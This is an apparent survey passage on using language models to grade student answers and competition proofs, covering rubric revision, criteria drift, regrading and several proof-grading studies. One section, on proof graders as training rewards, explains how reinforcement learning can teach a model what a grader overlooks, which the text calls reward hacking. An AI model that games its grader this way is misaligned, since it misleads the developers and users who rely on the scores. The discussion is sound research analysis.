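Li and colleagues designed GradeHITL to obtain the missing explanations (HITL stands for "human in the loop"). Like GradeOpt, it revises the rubric in response to the grader's mistakes, but it also asks an expert questions:

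1. The model grades answers with the current rubric.
2. It writes questions about the rubric, starting with the answers it was least confident about.
3. An expert answers the questions.
4. The program checks whether each explanation improves the grading, and keeps those that do.
5. A selector, which has learned which explanations are useful, chooses the ones to include when a model revises the rubric.

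Li and colleagues tested the system in 2025 with GPT-4o, on 1,376 answers by teachers to six questions about mathematics teaching. Its average accuracy was about 0.82, compared with 0.795 for GradeOpt. Accuracy was also about 0.795 when the program chose the expert's explanations at random, so adding explanations gave no advantage over GradeOpt unless the program selected them well.

With about 46 test answers per question, the lead of 2.5 percentage points is roughly seven answers out of 276. That is less than one standard error if the accuracies come from separate samples, so the leads over GradeOpt and random selection could both be due to chance. GradeHITL had a lower QWK than GradeOpt on the third question.

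The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from human knowledge, because only one expert took part and a language model answered some of the questions. A clearer test would have the expert and the model each answer every question, then compare the two revised rubrics on the same held-out answers.

Asking the expert about low-confidence answers first saves time, but it can miss a misunderstanding that produces high-confidence scores. A grader that treats any grouping as unitizing might give the pupil with the rows of eggs a point with high confidence, and the expert would never be asked about that answer. Some of the questions should therefore be about answers where the grader's high-confidence score differs from the human score.

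If the program keeps only explanations that improve agreement with the human scores, it can also discard correct ones. Suppose the expert correctly explains that rows of twelve are not enough, but the human graders had been giving the point for them. The program would discard the explanation because it lowers agreement. The instructor would learn more from seeing the conflict, since either the scores or the explanation must be wrong.

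### Learning criteria from comments

Experts often explain their judgments in comments on a draft. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, use these comments to build a rubric without asking the expert anything new:

1. A model reads past comments and writes a rubric. Each criterion describes when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria, and gives examples.
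2. For a passage that an expert has commented on, the model uses the rubric to predict the comment and lists the criteria it used.
3. The model compares its prediction with the expert's comment, rates the match from 0 to 10 and explains the rating.
4. The model revises the rubric. It receives each comment together with the prediction, the rating and the criteria used, so it can trace a bad prediction to a particular criterion.
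5. After ten rounds, the program picks the version that did best on validation documents.

In one experiment on research proposals for bachelor's theses, a reviewer doubted that a student could find 50 healthcare professionals and 50 education professionals willing to help. Under the first rubric, this comment counted as a complaint about missing detail in the methods. The revised rubric also covers whether the methods are feasible, which is closer to the reviewer's concern. An overall score for the proposal would not have shown that feasibility mattered.

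The table gives the average rating of the predicted comments. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rubrics, predicted the comments and rated the predictions. In the column for retrieved comments, the model saw the three past comments most similar to the passage instead of a rubric.

| Documents | Source of the comments | No rubric | Three retrieved comments | First rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
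| Research proposals | People | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays | People | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical chats | A model | 6.62 | 7.08 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| Six specialist fields, average | A model | 1.41 | 2.88 | 3.91 | 4.15 |

Across all nine tasks, the average rating rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.93 with the revised one. About 90% of that gain came from the six specialist fields, where a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, so the method had a consistent set of criteria to recover. A real reviewer's comments may not follow consistent criteria, and the gains on comments by people were only 0.42 and 0.73 points. The 0.42 gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.57 between runs without a rubric. The test used three proposals from a collection of just 12, all with comments by the same reviewer.

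Gemini may also favor its own predictions when it rates them. To check, Yoshida and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 predict comments in three of the specialist fields and kept Gemini as the judge. A learned rubric raised the average rating by about 1.5 points for both models, so self-preference does not explain the whole gain.

Comments leave out some information that scores provide. A comment identifies a fault but usually not how many points to deduct for it, and a reviewer may leave a passage without a comment because it is good or because commenting isn't worth the time. The model in the experiment was also given the passages to comment on, whereas a model grading answers would have to find the faults itself. A teacher with a few years of annotated essays could use this method to draft criteria, then use scored answers to help set the points.

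### Why experienced teachers write unclear rubrics

Comparing a model's decisions with human ones can also show teachers where their own rubric is unclear. In *AI-Supported Grading and Rubric Refinement for Free Response Questions*, Zhao, Fowler and colleagues (2026) did this in several computing courses with a grader built into PrairieLearn, an online assessment platform. The model applied a fixed set of rubric items to each answer, and the instructors compared its decisions with human graders' and used the differences to clarify the items over repeated rounds. Zhao and colleagues conclude that even experienced educators have difficulty writing rubrics that are both specific and interpretable.

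Rubric items may be unclear partly because instructors already know what they mean. The person who taught the course may think "explains why the algorithm is efficient" clearly requires a comparison of running times, even though the words don't mention one. Teaching assistants can work out the missing requirement from lectures or by asking a colleague, but the model has only the prompt. Adding a rule for every possible answer would make the item more specific but the rubric harder to understand.

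Some rubrics leave the model to decide how much partial credit to give, which is the instructor's job. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) gives an example from a question about a quantum algorithm. The rubric described a correct diagram with its symbols explained, and included the instruction to "determine an appropriate point allocation" for incomplete answers. One student drew a circuit-style sketch instead of the required rotation diagram, and the model awarded 2/3. The researchers replaced the instruction with explicit rubric items.

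They recommend that a rubric state when to award marks, which deductions are common, which alternative solutions are acceptable and how to treat an error carried forward from an earlier step. On another question, a refined rubric stopped the model from giving credit to the graphs with incorrect curvature that the researchers had identified. Because those graphs prompted the revision, new answers would be a better test.

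PrairieLearn's announcement of the grader, *Introducing AI grading* (Aenlle, 2026), also shows how much accuracy depends on the rubric. It reports accuracy above 99% on individual rubric items when the student's work was clear and the rubric "well-aligned." If instructors align a rubric by revising it until the model agrees with them, then "well-aligned" is partly defined by high accuracy. Knowing how much revision this took would help in interpreting that figure. In the bioinformatics course, Poličar and colleagues found that one round of revision, mostly rewording, was often enough.

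### Criteria that change during grading

Someone who explains a rubric may also change their mind about it after reading more answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, when nine software practitioners tried EvalGen, a tool for checking language model outputs. A model picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria for judging the results, and the participants gave individual outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

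Five of the nine graders wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift.

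Participants could also share a criterion but disagree about what it meant. All participants had a rule against hashtags in the output. For a tweet containing "#Nike," one wanted the model to leave out Nike entirely, while another wanted the name without the symbol. The program checked only for the symbol, so it matched only the second participant's intention.

People can also resist drift by overriding their own judgment. One participant twice gave an output a thumbs-down to stay consistent with earlier grades, not because the output seemed bad. A revision program that learned from those grades would treat them as the person's real opinion.

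The study is small, and its participants judged software output in sessions of at most 75 minutes. They had no published standard to follow and no students who could appeal. Still, Shankar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that instructors also update their rubrics as they encounter common errors.

A grader's scores can change even when their criteria haven't. Messer and colleagues had 28 people grade introductory Java assignments with a shared rubric for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation. Each person received one assignment twice, in separate batches. Of the 22 who didn't notice the repetition, only one gave it the same four grades both times. Graders also agreed poorly with one another, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.2 for correctness and below 0.1 for each of the other qualities. It is therefore worth asking a grader for the reason behind a new score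 before treating it as a new interpretation of the rubric.

Training can also change how strict a person is relative to others. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), one member of a five-person team had the lowest average score before a week of rubric training and the highest afterwards, while another went from highest to lowest. In a group this small, modest changes can reverse the order, but scores given before and after training may still reflect different standards. A program that uses both sets to tune a rubric could receive contradictory corrections.

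In one exercise in that study, graders were told to follow the rubric even if they disagreed with the resulting score. This instruction separates applying a standard from setting one. People who score answers for a tuning set could do the same and record their objections separately for the instructor to consider.

### Finding a standard or changing it

Whether a revision clarifies a standard or changes it depends on what the original criterion settled. The revised spoon rubric only made the original standard clearer. The hashtag rule left a question open, so each participant had to choose an answer. Another rule required all entities to be proper nouns, so accepting outputs in which only most of them are proper nouns changed the standard.

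An automatic revision loop does not distinguish between clarifying a rubric and making it more lenient. If human graders begin to accept weaker answers, the program will keep a more lenient rubric.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much such changes are genuine and how much they are only responses to the particular outputs people have seen. An instructor who has just read 40 incomplete explanations might start to accept them, while one who has read 40 excellent explanations might start to demand more. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of instructors the same initial rubric, then showing one group mostly weak answers and the other mostly strong ones. If the groups ended up with different requirements, the answers had influenced the standard.

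Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle if they spent more time grading, because new outputs can always raise new questions. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep refining the rules. A course has to stop revising its rubric at some point because students need their grades. The instructor can record whether each revision clarifies the rubric, fills a gap or changes the standard, and use that to decide whether to approve it. A higher agreement score can justify clarifying the rubric but not changing what students have to know.

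### Regrading earlier answers

Two students who give the same answer should get the same score, even if one was graded before a rubric revision and the other after. If an instructor changes the rubric after grading 40 of 100 answers, those 40 should be reviewed again.

Software automatically handles the easiest rubric revision, a new point value, because only the arithmetic changes. *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020) describes how Gradescope, an online grading tool that began at Berkeley, lets instructors change an item's points or description after grading has started. In HiTA, another grading tool, a new point value updates every submission to which the item already applies, according to its manual, *Grading Best Practices*.

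If an instructor rewords a rubric item to say that arranging eggs in rows is not unitizing, pupils who already received credit for it keep the point until someone regrades their answers on that item. A language model can do this inexpensively. According to Aenlle, GPT-5.4-mini graded 140 typed paragraphs in 20 seconds for 30 cents.

After an instructor revises one rubric item, regrading everything from scratch could introduce errors in the scores for unchanged items. It is safer to keep those scores and have the model reconsider only the revised item. The instructor can then read the answers whose decision changed. If the new wording changes the decision on 12 of 100 answers, reading those 12 takes far less time than grading the class again, though this check won't catch an answer that the model misjudged both times.

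It also matters whether a change raises or lowers a student's score. If an early answer lost a point because the grader misread the rubric, the student should get the point back. If the instructor decides to require more than the published rubric did, the new requirement should wait until the next course. Points given by mistake under the original rubric are harder to handle. Correcting the mistake before releasing grades treats everyone alike, but correcting it afterwards can upset plans the student has already made.

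An instructor might adopt a rule that regrading can only raise scores. This protects students from losing points, but it also turns random errors into extra points. If the model changes four decisions by chance, two in each direction, two students gain points they haven't earned and nobody loses any. Having a person read the answers whose scores changed would prevent most of these errors.

Messer and colleagues list appeals among the usual safeguards at British universities, along with second marking, in which another person checks a grade. But an appeal helps only the student who makes it. When an appeal succeeds because an item was ambiguous, similar answers should be regraded so that every student who gave one benefits.

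When the grading standard changes, the graded examples stored for the grader also need new scores. If a change makes 15% of them out of date and the program retrieves five for each new answer, about 56% of prompts will include at least one outdated score that contradicts the new rule. This assumes that the outdated examples are spread evenly.

Old scores on held-out answers also make the revised grader look worse than it is. If the new standard changes the correct score for 10% of those answers, a grader that applies it perfectly will measure as only 90% accurate, while one that still follows the old standard could reach 100%. The instructor should rescore the held-out answers before comparing the two rubrics, preferably without seeing either grader's output.

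## Grading proofs against a marking scheme

Setting a standard is harder for a proof than for a short answer. A grader can usually award points for each idea in a short answer separately, but the steps of a proof depend on one another. One false step can make the later steps worthless, even if they are correct in themselves. Two students can also prove the same statement in different ways, and a list of expected steps may fit only one of them. Partial credit causes the most trouble because it depends on how serious a gap is. A missing sentence may be a detail that any mathematician could supply or the whole difficulty of the problem.

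Unlike induction proofs, proofs for competition problems share no structure, so organizers write a separate marking scheme for each problem. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the points in each scheme add up to 7. A scheme may also list arguments that earn no points and mistakes that limit the score.

### A proof with one gap

The primes 3, 7, 11, 19 and 23 all leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A problem might ask students to prove that there are infinitely many such primes, with this marking scheme:

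| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Takes any finite list of these primes and builds a number N that leaves remainder 3 and that no prime on the list divides | 2 |
| Proves that N has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3 | 4 (only 1 for stating it without a reason) |
| Concludes that the list was incomplete | 1 |

Checking examples earns nothing, and a proof that claims N itself is prime gets at most 2 points.

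One student writes: "Take any finite list of these primes, multiply them together, multiply by 4 and subtract 1 to get N. Every prime on the list divides N + 1, so none of them divides N. Since N leaves remainder 3, it has a prime factor that does too. That prime is not on the list, so no finite list is complete."

Every sentence is true, but the third gives no reason. The missing reason is that N is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3, and a product of numbers that all leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1. The student earns 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points.

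The scheme gives the missing step more than half of the points because it distinguishes the problem from the familiar proof that there are infinitely many primes. A grader without the scheme might call this a minor omission and give 6 instead of 4, since the mathematics alone doesn't determine how many points the step is worth.

A second student writes the same proof but claims that N is prime. This is true for the list 3 (N = 11) and the list 3, 7 (N = 83), but false for the list 3, 7, 11, because N is then 923, or 13 × 71. The first and last steps would earn 3 points, but the cap lowers the score to 2.

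A third student never mentions a list, but shows that for every n, the number 4 × (1 × 2 × … × n) − 1 has a prime factor that is larger than n and leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The proof is complete and deserves 7, but a grader that applies the scheme literally might deny it the points for the list and the conclusion.

### Expert scores for 435 proofs

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested what a grader needs in its prompt to score proofs the way experts do. They collected 145 problems from six competitions, including the IMO and the undergraduate Putnam competition. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a proof for every problem. Five people with experience of national olympiads or Putnam-level mathematics scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers named the dataset ProofBench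 and used it to develop a grader called ProofGrader.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking schemes, working from the official solutions. Its instructions reserved at least 4 points for the main idea and allowed only the largest deduction to apply. In the scheme for a polynomial problem, a flawed lemma caps the score at 5, the total for the other steps. This cap stops the grader from offsetting the flaw with generous credit elsewhere.

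The experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. They used the schemes as a guide rather than a checklist, so a valid proof that took a different approach could still get full marks. Two or more people graded 40% of the proofs, with at least 90% agreement. The average score was 2.41 and the median was 1, so at least half of the proofs contained little or nothing of value.

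### What the grader needs in its prompt

The table gives the mean absolute error in points on the 0 to 7 scale. All six graders are models from 2024 and 2025.

| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
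| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model much more than the reference solution did. A reference solution shows how to complete the proof, but not how many points a partial proof should get. Without either, the models were too generous. GPT-4o gave an average of about 5 points to proofs that deserved an average of 2.4.

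Ma and colleagues suggest that a grader that cannot solve a problem cannot tell how much progress an attempt has made. On problems that o3 had failed to prove, it scored attempts 1.4 points higher without any reference material than with both documents. On problems it had proved, it scored them 0.9 points lower. The same pattern would appear if o3 gave middling scores whenever it lacked guidance, since the attempts at problems it failed to prove are probably mostly weak and the attempts at those it proved mostly good. If Ma and colleagues are right, newer models that solve more olympiad problems will need less help from a reference solution, though they still won't be able to guess how a particular scheme divides its 7 points.

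ProofGrader uses both documents, but only o3 did better with both than with the marking scheme alone. The comparison is not entirely fair because the prompts also differed. Graders given only the scheme were told to follow it exactly, while those given both documents were told that the scheme was advisory and that they should give points for equivalent steps.

Three of the models also graded with both the reference solution and the marking scheme, under a strict instruction to follow the scheme. Their errors were 1.10 for o3, 1.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.27 for o4-mini, all slightly higher than with the scheme alone. The reference solution seems to add little once the grader has a marking scheme. o3 probably improved because it was free to credit other approaches, but the same freedom made Gemini and o4-mini too generous.

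### Grading the same proof five times

ProofGrader runs o3 five times on each proof and takes the median score. This lowers the mean absolute error from an average of 0.981 points for a single run to 0.926. About 78% of the scores are within one point of the expert's, and the rest are off by two points or more.

The gain is small because most of the errors recur in every run. Averaging the five scores lowered the root mean square error (RMSE) from 1.265 to 1.169 points. If the errors had been independent and random, it would have fallen to 1.265/√5, or 0.57. By these figures, roughly four fifths of the squared error is systematic.

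Splitting the grading into two stages didn't help o3 either. Its mean absolute error rose from 0.96 to 1.07 when it judged whether the proof was correct and listed the errors before giving a score. For the weaker o4-mini, the error fell from 1.37 to 1.25.

Each of the three models tested for this was least accurate when grading its own proofs, although for DeepSeek-R1 the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean absolute error was 1.62 on its own proofs and about 1.2 on the other models' proofs. When grading, a model may accept the same false steps that it accepted when writing the proof.

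### When the marking scheme changes

In these tests, the grader had the same marking schemes as the experts. Ma and colleagues also gave o3 new schemes for the same problems and compared its scores with the experts' original scores.

| Marking schemes | Mean absolute error | Average over-scoring | Rank agreement within a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ones the experts used | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
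| New ones by Gemini 2.5 Pro, same instructions | 1.16 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| New ones by o3, same instructions | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Even a second scheme that the same model wrote from the same instructions raised the error by 0.19 points, more than three times the reduction from running the grader five times. With Gemini's new schemes, o3 ranked the proofs of a problem about as well as before, but it apparently gave different amounts of credit for the same progress.

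Ma and colleagues label the original schemes "human," but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those as well. The experiment therefore shows that the grader agrees most with people who scored from the same scheme, not that people write better schemes than models do. An instructor who has scored some proofs by one scheme should give the grader that scheme rather than a tidier one written later.

### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

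A grader can also choose among several proofs of the same problem. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and three experts scored all 464. Graders that also ran on o3 picked one proof per problem. ProofGrader's picks averaged an expert score of 4.14 out of 7. A grader that only labeled proofs right or wrong averaged 2.48, barely better than choosing at random. Always picking the proof with the highest expert score would give 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the right-or-wrong grader and the best possible picks.

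The right-or-wrong grader can't rank two proofs with the same label. If it rejects all 16, a nearly complete proof gets the same grade as one that gets nowhere. But the 0 to 7 scale is not enough by itself. A grader that used it without a marking scheme or reference solution also chose significantly worse proofs than ProofGrader did.

ProofGrader also outperformed a tournament in which o3 compared every pair of proofs. For 16 proofs, the tournament takes 120 comparisons, while ProofGrader takes 80 gradings. ProofGrader outperformed a knockout competition too, but the knockout takes less compute because it needs only 15 comparisons.

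Picking the best of several proofs is easier than scoring each one accurately. A grader that gives every proof of a problem two points too many will still pick the best one, but it would give the wrong score to every student who submits a single proof.

### Rubrics from reference solutions

When a problem has no marking scheme, a program can derive one from correct solutions. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using solutions from an online forum for competition mathematics:

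1. The model groups the known solutions by their similarity.
2. It finds the group that most resembles the new proof.
3. It breaks that solution into its main ideas and their smaller steps.
4. It divides 7 points among the main ideas.
5. It looks for errors in the new proof, including contradictions with the reference solution, and scores the proof against the rubric.

Only the second and fifth steps involve the new proof, so the program can store the results of the others and reuse them.

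Mahdavi and colleagues tried two refinements of the rubric. One gives each main idea points in proportion to how hard it is to think of, rated from 1 to 5. If the three steps of the prime problem were rated 2, 4 and 1, they would be worth 2, 4 and 1 points. The other gives points for milestones, which are intermediate statements that a student may prove by any method.

They tested the system on two collections of model-written proofs. The first came from MathArena, a site that evaluates models on recent competitions, and had human scores from 0 to 7. They left out most of the proofs that scored 0 because these would otherwise have dominated the collection. The second contained 90 proofs of problems from IMO shortlists, which people had graded on four levels. The table gives the mean absolute error in points and the QWK.

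| Method | MathArena: error | MathArena: QWK | Shortlist: error | Shortlist: QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for every proof | 1.87 | 0 | 1.68 | 0 |
| One prompt, no reference solution | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Similar reference solution, no rubric | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Derived rubric | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Derived rubric, points by difficulty | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
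| Derived rubric, points by milestone | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

With one prompt, the grader's error was larger than if it had given every proof the average score. A similar solution helped a little, and the rubric helped far more, which agrees with the ProofBench results.

The plain grader was still good at telling complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it was poor at assigning partial credit. It almost never gave a score below 3, even to proofs that had made no progress. One serious error is enough to show that a proof is incomplete, but fair partial credit also requires judging how much of the necessary work the student has done. If the grader can't finish the proof using the student's approach, solving the problem another way doesn't show how close the student was.

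Repeating the same method and averaging the scores gave no consistent improvement, except when the rubric assigned points by difficulty. Averaging four different methods worked better on the shortlist problems, with an RMSE of 1.52 points compared with 1.75 for the best single method, probably because methods that divide the points differently make different errors. This result is promising but tentative, since it comes from only 90 proofs.

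RefGrader's second step is a kind of retrieval, but it finds correct solutions rather than proofs that people have scored. ProofGrader doesn't retrieve scored proofs either, and neither system revises a marking scheme after comparing the grader's scores with human ones. So their results don't show whether these two methods, which help with short answers and induction exercises, also work for olympiad problems. Ma and colleagues did revise their instructions for writing schemes in response to experts' ratings. But they froze the instructions before testing the graders, so the tests can't show how much the revisions helped.

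### Accurate averages and wrong grades

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, a grader from Google DeepMind that is excellent at comparing groups of proofs but unreliable for a single one. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, a reference solution and specific grading guidelines. The model must score the proof 7 (correct), 6 (almost correct), 1 (partial progress) or 0 (incorrect).

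Fourteen models each wrote proofs for 60 problems, 30 basic and 30 advanced, and human experts scored all 840 proofs. The correlation between ProofAutoGrader's scores and the experts' was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. But these correlations compare each model's average score over 30 proofs. On the basic problems, the experts' averages ranged from 11.9% to 89.0% of the available points, so even a rough grader could put the models in nearly the right order.

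The effect is easy to estimate. The experts' averages on the basic problems have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on the 7-point scale. If the grader's errors are random and independent, with an RMSE of 2.7 points on each proof, the error of an average over 30 proofs is 2.7/√30, or about 0.5 points. The expected correlation is then

1.7 / √(1.7² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.96

A grader that is typically off by 2.7 points out of 7 could therefore produce the published correlation. ProofAutoGrader may be much more accurate than that, but we can't tell from the correlation. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

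Luong and colleagues also published a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each expert grade coincided with each ProofAutoGrader grade. The most common errors were between "incorrect" and "partial." Each changes a score by one point, so two errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, but both students still get the wrong grade.

Larger errors also have little effect on an average. In one case, a model proved a geometry problem by an unusual route and left a condition out of a lemma. The human grader gave the proof 6 points and ProofAutoGrader gave it 0, a difference that lowers an average over 30 proofs by only 0.2 points. ProofAutoGrader also tends to score too high overall, which a correlation doesn't measure.

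A harder test from the same researchers measures the accuracy of individual grades. It contains 1,000 proofs, divided about equally among the four categories, and the grader is given only the problem and the proof. The most accurate model, o3, put 54.0% of the proofs in the right category, and Gemini 2.5 Pro put 44.3%. ProofAutoGrader is given more information, so it should do better, but Luong and colleagues still recommend that people check its individual grades.

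### Proof graders as training rewards

Developers also use proof graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many proofs, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write proofs like those that scored well. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model this way. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write ProofBench-style marking schemes for their roughly 5,000 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to grade the proofs, because it was fast and nearly as accurate as a larger version.

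For each problem, the model wrote 16 proofs. The training method, GRPO, compares each proof's score r with the other scores for the same problem. In its usual form, the strength of the reward is

A = (r − average of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

If the scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, a proof that scores 6 has a value of 2, and the program reinforces it strongly. Scoring all 16 proofs too high by the same amount does no harm, because subtracting the average removes the excess. But if the grader scores one kind of false argument too high, the program will reinforce that kind of argument.

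This is why grading errors matter more in training than in a course. If a grader wrongly gives full marks to 2% of bad proofs, the error in a course affects only those proofs. In training, if a model writes 16 bad proofs for one problem, there is a 28% chance that at least one gets full marks, and the training program then treats that proof as the example to follow. Over thousands of problems, the model can learn what the grader overlooks instead of how to prove theorems, which researchers call reward hacking.

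QED-Nano's score on ProofBench problems rose from 19.5% before training to 33.3% after it had learned to imitate proofs by a larger model, and to 44.9% after reinforcement learning. On the problems that Luong and colleagues had collected, imitation raised the score from 20.4% to 39.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 40.0%. Gemini 3 Pro graded these tests, so the gain on ProofBench is unlikely to come only from weaknesses that only GPT-OSS-20B has, though the two graders could share some weaknesses.

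Qu and colleagues had an experienced evaluator from their team read a sample of the proofs. The evaluator agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's scores on most problems, though the model's scores were occasionally a little higher. The evaluator found no clear evidence of reward hacking. On one IMO problem, the two scores differed substantially. The proof relied on a long computation, and the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps in it. Qu and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate, because other models often tried similar computations on the same problem. But reward hacking doesn't require intent, because training will favor long computations if the grader regularly misses errors in them.

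A formal proof checker such as Lean can check whether every step of a proof written in its language is valid, but graders still need a rubric to decide how much credit an incomplete proof should get.

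## Proofs that only look right, and proofs that take another route

A marking scheme describes one way to prove a statement. A grader that relies too heavily on it can give credit to a wrong proof that resembles the scheme, or deny credit to a correct proof that uses a different method.

Suppose a problem asks students to show that in any group of two or more people, where knowing is always mutual, at least two know the same number of others in the group. The scheme uses the pigeonhole principle, by which two people must share a number if there are more people than possible numbers.

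| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| States that each of the n people knows between 0 and n − 1 others | 2 |
| Shows that only n − 1 of these values can occur together, because nobody can know everyone if somebody knows no one | 3 |
| Applies the pigeonhole principle | 2 |

One student writes, "Each of the n people knows between 0 and n − 1 others, which gives n − 1 possible numbers. By the pigeonhole principle, two people share a number." But there are n numbers from 0 to n − 1, so the student miscounted and missed the difficult part. A human grader would probably give 2 points, since the last step depends on the wrong count. A grader that only checks for the range, n − 1 and the name of the principle would give 7.

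Another student writes: "Let P be someone who knows the most people, and call that number k. If k is 0, everyone has the number 0. Otherwise, P and the k people P knows make k + 1 people, and each of them knows at least 1 and at most k people. So two of them share a number." This proof is complete and deserves 7 points, but it skips the first two steps of the scheme, so a literal grader would give it 2. The same grader would give the other student 7 points instead of the 2 that student deserves.

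### Planted errors in olympiad proofs

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 proofs that only look right. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 United States of America Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that should lose particular points under MathArena's marking schemes. About a third of the errors were logical gaps, and almost a quarter were misapplied theorems. Two experts independently scored each proof from 0 to 7, then agreed on a final score. Their first scores were identical for 58% of the proofs and within one point for 85%, with a QWK of 0.76.

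The researchers tested 20 models, though not all of them in every condition. One prompt contained the problem, a reference solution, the marking scheme and the proof to be graded, while the other contained only the problem and the proof.

In one case, the experts gave a geometry proof 2 points. Without the grading scheme, Moonshot's model Kimi-K2.5 gave the proof an average of 1.94 points over 16 attempts. It flagged the student's false claims that two parallel lines were perpendicular and that a certain quadrilateral was a rectangle. With the scheme and the reference solution, it gave the proof 7 points in all 16 attempts. It even gave credit for proving that a point M is the center of a particular circle, although it had marked that argument as broken when grading without the scheme.

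Ospanov and colleagues picked this case because it had one of the largest gaps they found for Kimi-K2.5. The table shows overall results for 11 models, using each model's most common score over 16 attempts. The last two columns give the average number of points by which each model scored too high (+) or too low (−).

| Grader | QWK without scheme | QWK with scheme | Average error without scheme | Average error with scheme |
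|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.49 | 0.65 | −1.08 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.64 | −0.06 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.42 | 0.63 | −1.35 | −0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.62 | −0.56 | +0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.13 | +1.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.25 | +1.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.33 | 0.45 | +1.58 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.31 | +1.81 |
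| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | −1.00 | +2.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 0.06 | +1.27 | +3.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.06 | +0.79 | +3.06 |

The scheme and reference solution raised QWK for 7 of these 11 models and lowered it for the other 4, though GPT-5 mini's drop is too small to mean much with 48 proofs. They also made most of the models more generous. Eight models gave scores that were too low on average without them, and ten gave scores that were too high with them. The paper's appendix reverses the meaning of positive and negative errors and concludes that models are stricter with the scheme, which contradicts the paper's definition of the error and its worked cases.

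The highest QWK for a model on these 48 proofs was 0.69, below the experts' 0.76. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached it with the scheme and the average of 16 attempts.

### Why a marking scheme can mislead the grader

Ospanov and colleagues attribute the drop in weaker models to surface matching. Each line of a scheme describes part of a correct proof, so a wrong proof that names the right theorem in the right place will seem to fit. They also suggest that a grader scoring each line separately may miss that a later step depends on an earlier mistake, and that asking how many of 3 points a student earned encourages a small deduction from 3 rather than a score of 0.

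GPT-5 mini's grading of a proof worth 0 points illustrates the second cause. The model identified that the student had defined a graph incorrectly and that the next steps relied on this definition, but it still gave those steps partial credit. Its average score was 5.62 with the scheme and 0.75 without it.

According to Ospanov and colleagues, stronger models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash carry an early error through to the later items. But their results do not divide neatly by model size. Gemini 3 Pro made the same mistake as GPT-5 mini on another proof that deserved 0. It took off points for a faulty definition but gave full credit for both steps that depended on it, and its most common score was 6. Kimi-K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, is not small either.

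Scoring line by line does not fully explain the problem. The researchers also gave Kimi-K2.5 the prompt from Google's ProofAutoGrader, which has the model verify every step and give a single overall score. With that prompt, its scores were 2.34 points too high on average, compared with 2.15 with the itemized prompt.

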